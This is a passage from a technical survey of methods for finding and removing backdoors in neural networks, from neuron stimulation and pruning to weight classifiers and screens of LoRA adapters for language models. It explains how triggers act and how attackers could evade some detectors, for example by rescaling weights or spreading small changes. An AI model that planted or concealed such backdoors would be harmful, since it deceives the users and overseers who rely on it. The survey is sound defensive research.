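The score uses the minimum because a backdoor should work on all the images, so a single image that doesn't respond lowers it. The subtraction filters out normal neurons that several classes share. In one classifier trained on CIFAR-10, for example, a normal neuron raised the scores of two classes by similar amounts, while a backdoor neuron mainly raised the target class's score.

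For networks that replace negative sums with zero, $Z_t(x,v)$ is made up of straight line segments in $v$ and can be calculated exactly. But with $N$ neurons per layer, the number of segments can grow as fast as $N^d$ over $d$ layers, and the exact calculation took hours on a complex model. Liu and colleagues therefore sampled values of $v$, adding more wherever three neighbouring points didn't lie on a straight line.

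In the three invented networks from the previous section, raising the single trigger unit to 1 changes the answer on an ordinary stop sign. Raising either of the redundant units does too, although removing units one at a time missed them. Raising one unit of the joint pair changes the answer only above 1.25, a value the yellow square never produces. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on one neuron being enough to change the answer, and that testing groups of neurons would greatly enlarge the search.

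A normal neuron that recognises a distinctive feature of a class can also score highly, so the method includes a further step to check for a backdoor. It uses gradients to search for an input pattern that pushes the suspicious neuron's activation into the range where the model predicts the target class. Liu and colleagues expected this search to fail for most normal neurons, because their activations are hard to change without changing those of many other neurons. If adding the pattern makes the model assign all the clean images to the same class, they call the model compromised. The investigator can also use the pattern as a candidate trigger, adding it to clean images to compute TAC, Shapley values and the other scores that require a trigger.

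Liu and colleagues tested the method on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models with seven architectures. Using one image per class, it detected over 90% of the backdoored models in most settings. They compared it with Neural Cleanse, which doesn't use the activations of individual neurons but searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign every image to a given class. When the trigger covered 6% of a CIFAR-10 image, Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of backdoors with all 50,000 training images and 20% with ten images. They also scanned 30 models downloaded from the internet and found suspicious behaviour in at least one, but nobody knew whether an attacker had altered it.

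Scanning became too slow as the models grew more complicated. Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners, including ABS and Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours to check one of TrojAI's object-detection models, while the competition allowed 10 minutes. For image classifiers, a successor called K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99%. It works on one candidate class at a time and favours classes whose reconstructed trigger is small or shrinking quickly.

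### Neurons that are easy to switch on

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, changed neurons' incoming weights and biases instead of their activations. They multiplied the weights of neuron $k$ by $1+\delta_k$ and its bias by $1+\xi_k$, keeping $\delta_k$ and $\xi_k$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and used gradients to find the changes that caused the most errors on clean images. On CIFAR-10, changes of the same size caused more errors in two backdoored models than in a clean one. The backdoored models assigned most of the misclassified images to the target class, although none contained a trigger.

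For example, suppose that on an ordinary stop sign, a trigger neuron's weighted inputs add up to 2.0 and its bias is −2.2, so the total is −0.2 and the neuron outputs 0. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, multiplying the weights by 1.4 and the bias by 0.6 changes the total to $2.8 - 1.32 = 1.48$, and the neuron fires without a yellow square. If the bias were −5, the same changes would give $2.8 - 3.0 = -0.2$, and the neuron would still output 0. The method therefore works best on backdoor neurons already close to firing.

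Wu and Wang perturbed all the neurons at once, which shows that the model is fragile but not which neurons are responsible. To identify them, they gave each neuron a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and chose the masks by solving

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\, L(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

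Here $L$ is the average loss on clean data, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the $n$ neurons, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's number. The term with $\alpha$ keeps the model accurate on clean inputs. The other term penalises masks that leave the model fragile, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. A perturbation can raise a neuron's weights to 1.4 times their original size with $m_k=1$, but only to 0.4 times with $m_k=0$. With $m_k=0$, the trigger neuron in the example would get a total of at most $0.8-1.32=-0.52$ and stay inactive.

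The algorithm starts with all masks at 1. In each round, it draws random perturbations, takes one gradient step that makes them more harmful, and adjusts the masks to reduce the combined loss. After 2,000 rounds, Wu and Wang removed every neuron whose mask had fallen below 0.2. A small set of clean images was enough because the algorithm learns only one mask per neuron, and ResNet-18, the image classifier they used, has 4,810 neurons by their count but about 11 million weights.

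With 500 clean images and $\alpha = 0.2$, the procedure reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to below 1% for five of six attacks, and to 3.98% for the sixth. Clean accuracy fell by 1.47 percentage points on average. With $\alpha = 1$, which leaves out the perturbations, no mask came close to 0.

However, a more thorough search for the worst perturbation sometimes made the results worse. The table shows the results for an attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image.

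| Perturbation limit $\epsilon$ | Gradient steps per round | Neurons removed | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.19% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 0.90% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.46% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.34% |

In the last row, the algorithm removed the most neurons and still left almost a third of the attack. According to Wu and Wang, large, carefully chosen perturbations make many normal neurons look sensitive too, so the algorithm can no longer pick out the backdoor neurons. A low mask value therefore indicates fragility under particular settings, which is only loosely related to carrying the backdoor. A defender can't use the attack success rate to choose the settings, because measuring it requires the trigger. Wu and Wang suggest tuning the settings on a known attack such as BadNets and reusing them. This worked across the attacks they tried, but it assumes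 that an unknown attack responds similarly.

### Statistics left over from training

In the same year, the group that defined TAC proposed another way to find backdoor neurons. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, by Zheng, Tang and colleagues, examines pre-activations, the sums that a neuron computes before applying $\phi$. In a normal neuron, the pre-activations for many images form roughly a single bell curve, even when some of the images contain the trigger. In a typical backdoor neuron, the pre-activations for images with the trigger form a separate hump.

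Finding the two humps requires the poisoned training set, but the investigator doesn't need to know which images are poisoned. Zheng and colleagues rescaled each neuron's pre-activations to a variance of 1 and calculated their differential entropy, $-\int p(z)\log p(z)\,dz$, where $p$ is the distribution of the rescaled values. For a given variance, a bell curve has the highest entropy, so two humps lower it. On CIFAR-10, they removed neurons whose entropy was more than three standard deviations below the average for their layer. This test can't work with clean images alone, because they don't produce the second hump.

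For investigators who have only clean images, they used a trace that training leaves in the model. Many image networks contain batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel's values by their mean and variance. During training, the network stores running averages of both for later use. If some training images were poisoned, the stored averages include them. An investigator can therefore compute the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ on clean images and compare them with the stored values $\tilde\mu_k$ and $\tilde\sigma_k$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

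$$D_k = \log\frac{\tilde\sigma_k}{\sigma_k} + \frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k-\tilde\mu_k)^2}{2\tilde\sigma_k^2} - \frac12$$

A normal neuron should score close to 0. Suppose a backdoor neuron has a mean of 0 on clean images and 5 on poisoned ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. If 10% of the training images were poisoned, the stored mean would be 0.5 and the stored variance 3.25, so $D_k$ would be 0.28. If only 1% were poisoned, $D_k$ would be 0.012, more than twenty times smaller. Zheng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the images by default, so their results may not hold for attacks that poison a smaller share.

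Stored averages can also differ from clean ones for reasons unrelated to an attack, for instance if the investigator's photographs come from a different camera. Comparing each neuron with the rest of its layer removes some of this difference, but only if most neurons shift similarly. Zheng and colleagues didn't test attackers who edit the weights directly, which can leave the stored averages unchanged. The test also can't be used on models without batch normalisation, including most language models.

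Where it applies, the test is fast. With 500 images it took 0.39 seconds, compared with 14.59 seconds for Fine-Pruning and 25.68 for Adversarial Neuron Pruning. Ten clean images were enough against three of the attacks.

### The pruning methods on the same attacks

Zheng and colleagues also ran the two older pruning methods on their own backdoored models. The table gives the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after each defence, with 500 clean images.

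| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target class | 100.00% | 2.97% | 3.53% | 1.60% |
| BadNets, each class sent to the next | 93.89% | 66.82% | 86.22% | 0.72% |
| Trigger added without changing labels | 98.83% | 99.36% | 11.76% | 7.03% |
| Slight warping of the image | 99.67% | 1.03% | 0.51% | 3.39% |
| Pattern blended into the image | 99.62% | 90.92% | 5.03% | 2.71% |
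| Artificial reflection | 98.40% | 75.98% | 26.96% | 6.48% |
| Trigger that varies with the image | 97.91% | 16.13% | 10.61% | 0.64% |

On average, the attack success rate is about 50% after Fine-Pruning, 21% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning and 3% after the batch-statistics method. But each method tends to look best in the paper that introduced it. In Wu and Wang's tests, Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced the success rate of an attack of the kind in the last row to 0.88%, compared with 10.61% here. The type of target also does not easily explain the method's worst result here, 86.22%, since Wu and Wang reduced the success rate of another attack with several target classes to 0.86%.

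On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the two newer methods failed on different attacks. The reflection attack still had a 23.79% success rate after the batch-statistics method was applied, compared with 0.21% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning. The warping attack's success rate was 0.01% after the batch-statistics method and 86.98% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning. Neither method's assumption about backdoor neurons therefore holds for every attack, even in this small set.

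A low attack success rate is also weak evidence of precision. A method that achieves it has removed enough backdoor neurons to break the attack, but many of the other neurons it removed may have been unrelated to the attack.

### Recognising compromised models from attribution patterns

The pruning methods start from a model that the defender already distrusts. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020), from SRI International, a research institute that took part in TrojAI, uses attributions to decide whether a model is compromised. The method scores how much each neuron in the network's second-to-last layer contributes to classes that the network did not choose. For an ordinary stop sign, it would measure each neuron's contribution to the score for "speed limit", even though the model classifies the image as "stop". The paper uses the term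 "ghost neurons" for those that contribute strongly to the same wrong class across many clean images.

For each possible target class, they ranked the neurons by this score and raised the activations of the highest-ranked ones to twice the layer's maximum, a few neurons at a time. After each step, they measured accuracy on clean images, which gave one accuracy curve per class. In a compromised model, accuracy should collapse after a few neurons for the true target class are raised, whereas in a clean model it should decline more gradually.

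Sikka and colleagues then trained a separate neural network to recognise backdoored models from their curves. It converts every curve into a list of features and keeps the highest value of each feature across the classes, so it can compare models with different numbers of classes. Training it requires many other models that are known to be clean or backdoored. They used four collections of 810 to 1,104 models each, half of them backdoored, and trained on 80% of each collection.

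Sikka and colleagues expect ghost neurons to respond both to the trigger and to normal features, and they show an example that does. The evidence from BadNets also points to some activity on clean signs. Fine-Pruning instead assumes that backdoor neurons are inactive on clean data, as the trigger units in the invented networks are: they output exactly 0 on ordinary stop signs. Fine-Pruning would remove these units first, but counterfactual attribution would rank them last, because their gradient times activation is 0 for every class. Both types of neuron probably exist, and if so, an investigator who uses only one of the methods will miss some of them.

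They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen compromised model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. The table compares a version of their method that uses integrated gradients against Neural Cleanse and Cassandra. Cassandra tests how easily small changes to the input can fool a model.

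| Models | Counterfactual attributions | Cassandra | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| TrojAI round 1 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| TrojAI round 2 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| TrojAI round 3 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

The abstract claims consistent gains of over 10% on earlier methods, but the only clear gain over Cassandra is in round 2. The difference in round 3 is 0.01, while the method's results varied by about 0.04 between random splits of the models.

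Detection also depended heavily on how many classes the trigger affected. Among round 2 models, a convolutional version of the detector reached an AUC of 0.95 when the trigger worked on every class, 0.63 when it worked on two, and 0.55, barely better than guessing, when it worked on one. If the trigger affects only stop signs, raising the trigger neuron's activation may not change how the model classifies other signs, and so may barely affect the accuracy curve. ABS has a similar weakness because its score is the minimum over images of different classes. Detection also worked better when the triggers were coloured polygons (AUC 0.83) than when they were photographic filters (0.65), which alter the whole image.

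SRI later applied the idea of learning from attributions to agents trained by reinforcement learning. As Reese and colleagues describe it, the agents had to cross a simulated world while avoiding lava. For a set of situations without a trigger, the researchers calculated the derivative of each action's score with respect to each input:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is one part of what the agent observes and $z_i$ is its score for action $i$. They also computed derivatives for the agent's estimate of future reward. In the published example, negative attributions discouraged the clean agent from moving into the lava, but the compromised agent had none. A classifier trained on these derivatives and a measure of the agent's uncertainty about its next action reached an AUC of 99%. Without any adjustment, it reached 98% on a version with randomised worlds.

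These results are much better than those for image classifiers, but both test sets involve the same kind of task. The derivatives describe the agent's sensitivity to its inputs, so they help to decide whether an agent is compromised, but they don't identify any neurons. Another SRI method measures which neurons are active together. In compromised image networks, the researchers found loops of correlated neurons that connected early layers to late ones. However, Reese and colleagues describe the method as using inputs with triggers, so it doesn't suit an investigator who has only clean data.

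### Requirements and current limits

The methods differ mostly in what the investigator must have besides the model.

| Method | Clean data | Other requirements | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | A validation set, plus data for fine-tuning | Enough computing power to retrain | An order of removal |
| ABS | One image per class | A separate search for each suspicious neuron | Suspicious neurons, a candidate trigger and a verdict |
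| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 500 images in the main tests | Settings tuned on a known attack | A mask value for each neuron |
| Batch statistics | 10 to 500 images on CIFAR-10, 5,000 on Tiny-ImageNet | Batch normalisation in the model | A mismatch for each neuron |
| Counterfactual attributions | A few labelled images | Hundreds of models known to be clean or backdoored | A ranking for each class and a verdict |

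The collection of labelled models is the hardest requirement to meet, since somebody has to train them and they should resemble the suspect model. For another SRI detector, which classifies reconstructed triggers, Reese and colleagues report that accuracy rose by about 10% each time the number of training models grew tenfold. Comparing batch statistics requires far less, only a few images and less than a second of computing, but a mismatch alone doesn't give the investigator a trigger for checking the result.

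Fine-Pruning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and batch statistics also rank the neurons of a model that nobody attacked, so a ranking alone doesn't show that a model was compromised. ABS and the attribution classifiers do judge whether a model was compromised, although both can raise false alarms. None of the methods is designed to find ordinary label flipping, and Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from ABS. The methods also don't identify which weights the attacker changed. In the circuit with neurons A and B, stimulation could flag B even though the attacker changed only a weight into A.

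In January 2026, Reese and colleagues drew conclusions about broad families of methods rather than individual algorithms. They judge trigger reconstruction, the family that includes ABS, to be arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew larger. Detectors that worked for images often failed for language until teams adapted them extensively. Removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model remained an unsolved problem. They consider traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, partly because there are too many possible text inputs to search and partly because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

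## Finding altered weights without running the model

The methods in the previous section need at least a few clean inputs. An investigator who has none, or who has thousands of downloaded models to screen, can still examine the weights. Nobody can tell whether a weight of 0.3 was altered just by looking at it, so the investigator has to compare it with the other weights in the same model, the weights of other models, or the weights the model had before the suspected attack.

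### Outliers within one model

In a backdoored model, a small trigger has a large effect. Zheng and colleagues reasoned that some channels must therefore amplify small changes in the image far more than others do. The most that a channel can amplify a change is its Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in the channel's output and the change in the image that causes it. Computing this exactly is impractical for a deep network, but the weights alone give an upper bound for channel $k$ in layer $l$:

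$$\lVert F_k^{(l)} \rVert_{\mathrm{Lip}} \le \lVert w_k^{(l)} \rVert_2 \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma(W^{(i)})$$

Here $w_k^{(l)}$ is the list of weights that feed the channel, $\lVert w_k^{(l)} \rVert_2$ is its length (the square root of the sum of squares), and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the largest factor by which layer $i$ can stretch a change in its inputs. For a neuron with two incoming weights, 3 and 4, the length is $\sqrt{9+16}=5$. Changing its inputs by 0.6 and 0.8, a change of length 1, raises its weighted sum by 5, and no other change of length 1 has a larger effect. If the layer before it can stretch changes by a factor of at most 2, the bound for the neuron is 10.

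All the channels in a layer share the same product, so comparing them requires only each channel's own weights. Channel Lipschitz Pruning, the method that Zheng and colleagues built on this bound, gives each channel a score $\sigma(W_k)$, the most that its own filter weights can stretch a change. It removes the channel if

$$\sigma(W_k) > \mu + u\,s$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that layer. They set $u$ to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny-ImageNet.

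Suppose a layer has 64 channels. The scores of 63 of them average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the remaining channel, which detects the yellow square, scores 2.0. The whole layer then has a mean of 1.02 and a standard deviation of 0.16, so with $u=3$ the threshold is 1.49, well below the trigger channel's score. But if eight channels scored 2.0, they would raise the mean to 1.13 and the standard deviation to 0.34. The threshold would then be 2.16, and the method would remove nothing. In general, if a share $p$ of the channels have the same high score, they lie at most $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the mean. This bound exceeds 3 only when $p$ is below one tenth, so the method works best when a backdoor uses few channels.

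Zheng and colleagues tested their pruning method against seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. It cut the average attack success rate from 98.72% to 2.81%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.67 percentage points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the attack success rate fell from 97.47% to 1.89%. The procedure took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. When the researchers varied the poisoning rate between 1% and 10% for five of the attacks, the highest attack success rate after pruning was 10.04%.

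The threshold is harder to set without data than these results suggest. Values of $u$ between 3 and 4 worked for most architectures, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which failed on the other architectures. A defender with no data can't measure clean accuracy after pruning, so they can't tell whether the threshold was too low.

Channel Lipschitz Pruning identifies channels with unusually large weights, which may or may not be the ones the attacker altered. Training can also give a channel large weights because it detects something useful. An attack can also work through small changes, as in the earlier example of a neuron whose 4,096 incoming weights each rose by 0.001. If those weights were originally about 0.02 in size, the length of the weight vector was about 1.28 and the attack changed it by at most 0.064, so the score would barely change.

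An attacker could also hide a large score, because the rescaling that changes a neuron's TAC without changing the network's answers changes this score too.

Reese and colleagues describe a test from the University of California, San Diego, that looks for an outlier among the classes instead. In most image networks, the features that reach the final layer are never negative, and each class has its own row of weights that turns those features into a score. If a trigger sends every kind of image to "speed limit", the row for "speed limit" has to respond to a much wider range of features than the other rows, so it accumulates large positive weights. The investigator sums the weights in each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the full range. If nine classes have sums between 1.0 and 1.6 and "speed limit" has a sum of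 4.0, then $Q = 2.4/3.0 = 0.8$, a clear outlier. The test suggests a target class but doesn't identify the neurons involved, and its reasoning doesn't apply to a trigger that works only on stop signs. The natural variation between rows also differs between architectures, so a reliable threshold requires many other models for comparison.

### Learning from clean and poisoned models

With a collection of models labelled clean or poisoned, an investigator can train a classifier to find differences in their weights. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, measured the average size of the weight matrices in clean and poisoned TrojAI models. The two distributions overlapped so much that the measure was no better than guessing, although poisoned models might be expected to have larger weights because they have to react strongly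 to a small trigger.

This doesn't contradict the results of Channel Lipschitz Pruning, because one enlarged channel hardly affects the length of a whole matrix. In a layer of 64 channels, each of length 1, the matrix has length 8. Doubling one channel's length raises that to 8.19, a change that ordinary variation between models can easily hide.

Huster and colleagues therefore used individual weights. They wrote all the weights of a model as one long list $\theta$ and estimated the probability that the model was poisoned with logistic regression:

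$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c\,\cdot\,\theta + b)}}$$

The classifier learns one coefficient in $c$ for each weight, and a constant $b$. A model may have tens of millions of weights, so they first selected the most informative ones:

1. Train a small classifier on each block of weights separately, and keep the 25 blocks that best predict which held-out models are poisoned.
2. Use each remaining weight on its own as a detector, and measure its AUC across the labelled models.
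3. Keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5, in either direction.

Selecting from so many candidate weights is risky when there are few models. With 10 clean and 10 poisoned models, a weight that has nothing to do with the poisoning has about a 1 in 92,000 chance of separating them perfectly. Among 10 million such weights, about 100 would look like perfect detectors by chance. With 25 models of each kind, the expected number is practically zero. This is probably part of why the method generally needed about 50 training models to work well.

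### Removing the arbitrary order of neurons

Comparing the weight at the same position in different models assumes that it does the same job in each. A network with two hidden neurons might have incoming weights of 3 and −1 and outgoing weights of 2 and 5. Listing the neurons in the opposite order gives incoming weights of −1 and 3 and outgoing weights of 5 and 2. Every weight in the list is now different, but the network computes the same answers. Ten hidden neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and training from a random start may produce any of them.

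Huster and colleagues tried to align the models' neurons before comparing them, but nothing reliably beat sorting the weights in each block from smallest to largest. In the example, both versions then have incoming weights of −1 and 3 and outgoing weights of 2 and 5. But sorting loses track of which incoming weight goes with which outgoing weight. If the neuron with incoming weight 3 had outgoing weight 5 instead of 2, the network would give different answers but have the same sorted lists.

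The table gives the AUC with and without sorting.

| Models | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI round 11, MobileNet | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI round 11, ResNet | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
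| TrojAI round 11, vision transformer | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network probably keep their neurons in roughly the same positions, so sorting the neurons discards useful information. This doesn't explain why the unsorted classifier reached an AUC of 1.00 on one set of TrojAI's reinforcement-learning models and 0.89 on another, since those models also started from random weights. It is also uncertain how much sorting hurts detection in fine-tuned models, because the sorted version scored 0.99 on the official test for round 11.

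Sorting also helped when Huster and colleagues trained the classifier on models with one type of trigger and tested it on models with another. Across four such tests on small clothing images, the classifier had an AUC of 0.83 to 1.00 with sorting and 0.45 to 0.63 without it.

Other TrojAI teams used features that don't depend on order in the first place. A pipeline from the International Computer Science Institute summarised each layer or channel with statistics such as its extremes, mean, variance and singular values (which measure how strongly a matrix stretches inputs in different directions), and passed them to a standard classifier. SRI designed a neural network whose output can't change when the neurons change places. The underlying mathematics is easiest to see for a function of a simple list of weights $x_1, \dots, x_n$. If order doesn't matter, and the function contains no terms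 above squares and products of two weights, it must have the form

$$f(x) = a + b\sum_i x_i + c\sum_i x_i^2 + d\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2$$

It has only four numbers to learn, however long the list, whereas without the restriction a list of just three weights needs 13. Reese and colleagues report that on one set of malware detectors, SRI's network reached an AUC of 0.80 from the raw weights, compared with 0.67 for an order-independent network that used histograms of weights and singular values. But using raw weights takes a lot of memory, and ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights exceeded the 24 gigabytes on the team's graphics processor.

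### Performance across tasks and model sizes

Classifiers trained on weights did well in most of the TrojAI rounds. Huster and colleagues compared their unsorted linear classifier with the competition in six rounds, and its AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00 in five of them, although they used the same procedure for every task and most rivals tailored theirs. In the sixth, an object-detection round with different triggers in the training and test models, its AUC was 0.52. The best competing method, which reconstructed triggers, reached 0.93, and the pipeline based on summary statistics reached 0.75. That pipeline scored 0.99 in two rounds of malware detectors but only 0.72 in a third, so success on one set of models doesn't guarantee success on the next, even when the task is similar.

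Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets available, and that it degrades significantly on large, complex ones. They attribute the difference to spare capacity. A small network that needs nearly all its weights for its main task has little room for a backdoor, so planting one requires conspicuous changes. In a large network with an easy task, many slight changes can add up to a strong backdoor without any of them standing out.

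The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. With the dataset and trigger type held fixed, detection got worse as the models grew. Among question-answering models, the linear classifier also did better on the less complex Electra and DistilBERT than on RoBERTa, though these architectures differ in more than size. But larger models have more features to choose from, so a classifier needs more labelled models to train on if it is to avoid chance findings. Some of the decline may therefore come from too few labelled models rather than from better-hidden backdoors.

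These classifiers all estimate the probability that the whole model is compromised, but they don't locate the alteration. A large coefficient identifies a weight that tended to differ between the clean and poisoned training models, but the attacker may not have changed that weight in the suspect model. After sorting, each feature is a rank, such as the 500th-smallest value in a block, rather than a fixed weight. Reese and colleagues list the lack of explicit evidence as a weakness, since the classifier produces no trigger to test. They suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen and then trying to reconstruct a trigger for the models it flags.

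### Subtracting the clean predecessor

If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the investigator can compare the two directly. For each weight matrix, the difference is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$$

The difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the earlier model is the most direct evidence available of what changed, because it is an exact record and requires no assumption about what backdoors look like. The neurons in the two models can be matched by position, since fine-tuning starts from the earlier model. But fine-tuning usually changes most of the weights, so the differences need to be summarized.

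Singular value decomposition provides one by splitting the difference into separate directions:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Here $v_i$ is a pattern of input activations and $u_i$ is a pattern of outputs, both unit vectors, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the link between them. When the input equals $v_i$, the fine-tuned layer adds $\sigma_i u_i$ to the original layer's output.

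The decomposition can expose coordinated changes that are individually tiny. Suppose an attack raises all 4,096 incoming weights of a neuron by 0.001, and ordinary training moves every other weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix up or down by 0.001 at random. Ranking the changes by size would not reveal the attack, because they are all the same size. The attack's changes to that one neuron have a singular value of $0.001 \times \sqrt{4096} = 0.064$, which is still hidden among the random changes, whose singular values reach about 0.128. But if the attack changes 16 neurons in the same way, the singular value rises to 0.256, well above those of the random changes.

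Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used this decomposition to monitor language models. In every layer, they decomposed the changes to two matrices, one that produces the output of the attention heads and the other that of the feed-forward neurons, and kept the 20 strongest directions from each. Finding the directions requires no data, but finding out what they do requires running the model on inputs.

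While the model is in use, the system measures the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each output pattern $u_i$. This ranges from −1 to 1, with 1 meaning that the two point in the same direction. The system records the lowest and highest values so far for each pattern. If ordinary prompts have produced values between −0.12 and 0.15 for a pattern, and a new prompt produces 0.41, the system flags the prompt and extends the range to include 0.41, so it may miss the same trigger the second time.

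If $n$ ordinary prompts arrive in random order, the latest has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and a $1/n$ chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the probability of a false alarm on that prompt is therefore at most about $2t/n$. For a model with 32 layers and 40 directions in each, $t$ is 1,280, and this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 prompts. Actual rates can be much lower, because one unusual prompt often sets records in many directions at once.

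Zhong and Raghunathan tested the system on models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged between 93% and 100% of the conversations that contained a trigger and less than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it flagged only 67% of the conversations with a trigger, which they attribute to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", already being common in the ordinary prompts. In one model they examined closely, a single direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful. That direction was the twelfth-strongest in its matrix, so an investigator who looked only at the largest change would have missed it.

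The method locates an alteration more precisely than a population classifier does, since each direction belongs to a particular matrix in a particular layer. But a direction usually spreads over many neurons, and nobody learns that it carries a backdoor until an input activates it. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an audit can't find a backdoor if none of the prompts contains its trigger. Detection is also less reliable without the clean predecessor. When they decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the predecessor's, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

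### Screening LoRA adapters

Sometimes the weight changes are stored separately, so there is no need to subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. It leaves the original model unchanged and stores the update to each matrix as the product of two much smaller ones. People share these updates, called adapters, on public sites, where anyone can inspect them.

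Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, combined the difference from a predecessor with a population of labelled examples. They expected a backdoor to be a simple link from a trigger to a response, which should concentrate the update in a few strong directions. One of their measures is the share of the largest singular value in the total:

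$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

An update with singular values of 8, 1 and 1 has $E = 0.8$, and one with values of 4, 3 and 3 has $E = 0.4$. The detector is a logistic regression trained on 20 numbers, which are this share and four other statistics for each of four attention matrices in a single layer. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, it was built from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested on 100 new ones. It classified every test adapter correctly. As in the TrojAI models, the overall size of an update was a weak clue on its own, with an average AUC of 0.57 to 0.61, while the concentration measure reached 0.75 to 0.83.

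The detector got its perfect score on adapters with the same two types of trigger, at the same poisoning rates, as those used to build it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker isn't trying to evade detection. The result therefore shows only that the detector can recognise new examples of known attacks.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested a simpler statistic, which measures how unevenly the size of an adapter's update is distributed across its matrices. It separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but its AUC fell to 0.65 for a related model with 7 billion. In the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the amount of poison did. Only four of the 23 adapters in that comparison were clean, so the exact AUC is uncertain. A detector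 trained on several statistics might have done better.

Lelle also checked whether the most altered matrices had the most effect on the behaviour. In the smaller model, poisoning increased the update most in the feed-forward "gate" matrices. But activation patching in the middle and later layers had the strongest effect when applied to the "down" matrices, where it cut the response to the trigger from 73% to 3%, compared with 10% for the gate matrices. The difference between 3% and 10% is small, but in this case the weights that changed most were not the strongest cause of the behaviour.

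### Harmless training also leaves traces

The difference between two models' weights reflects all the training that separates them, including legitimate training. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their decomposition to three popular chat models, OLMo, Qwen and Llama, and ran a million conversations through each to see what activated the resulting directions. They found directions for refusing requests, solving mathematics problems, translating text and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. In Qwen, 26 directions involved emoji, and the model used emoji in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. Behaviour like this isn't evidence of an attack, even if the developers never documented it.

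The strength or number of directions is also a poor guide. OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could compare it with their findings. Midjourney prompts made up about 0.1% of a sample of that data and produced three directions, whereas political content made up at least 1.7% and produced none. Rare, unusual training data can therefore show up more clearly in the weights than common data, whether or not anyone added it maliciously.

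Safety measures can look much like backdoors in this kind of analysis. The same system also flagged up to 95% of conversations about topics that developers had deliberately trained a model to forget or to refuse. Removing such a direction can do harm. Zhong and Raghunathan did this by subtracting the part of the activations $a$ that lies along the direction:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a - (a \cdot u_i)\,u_i$$

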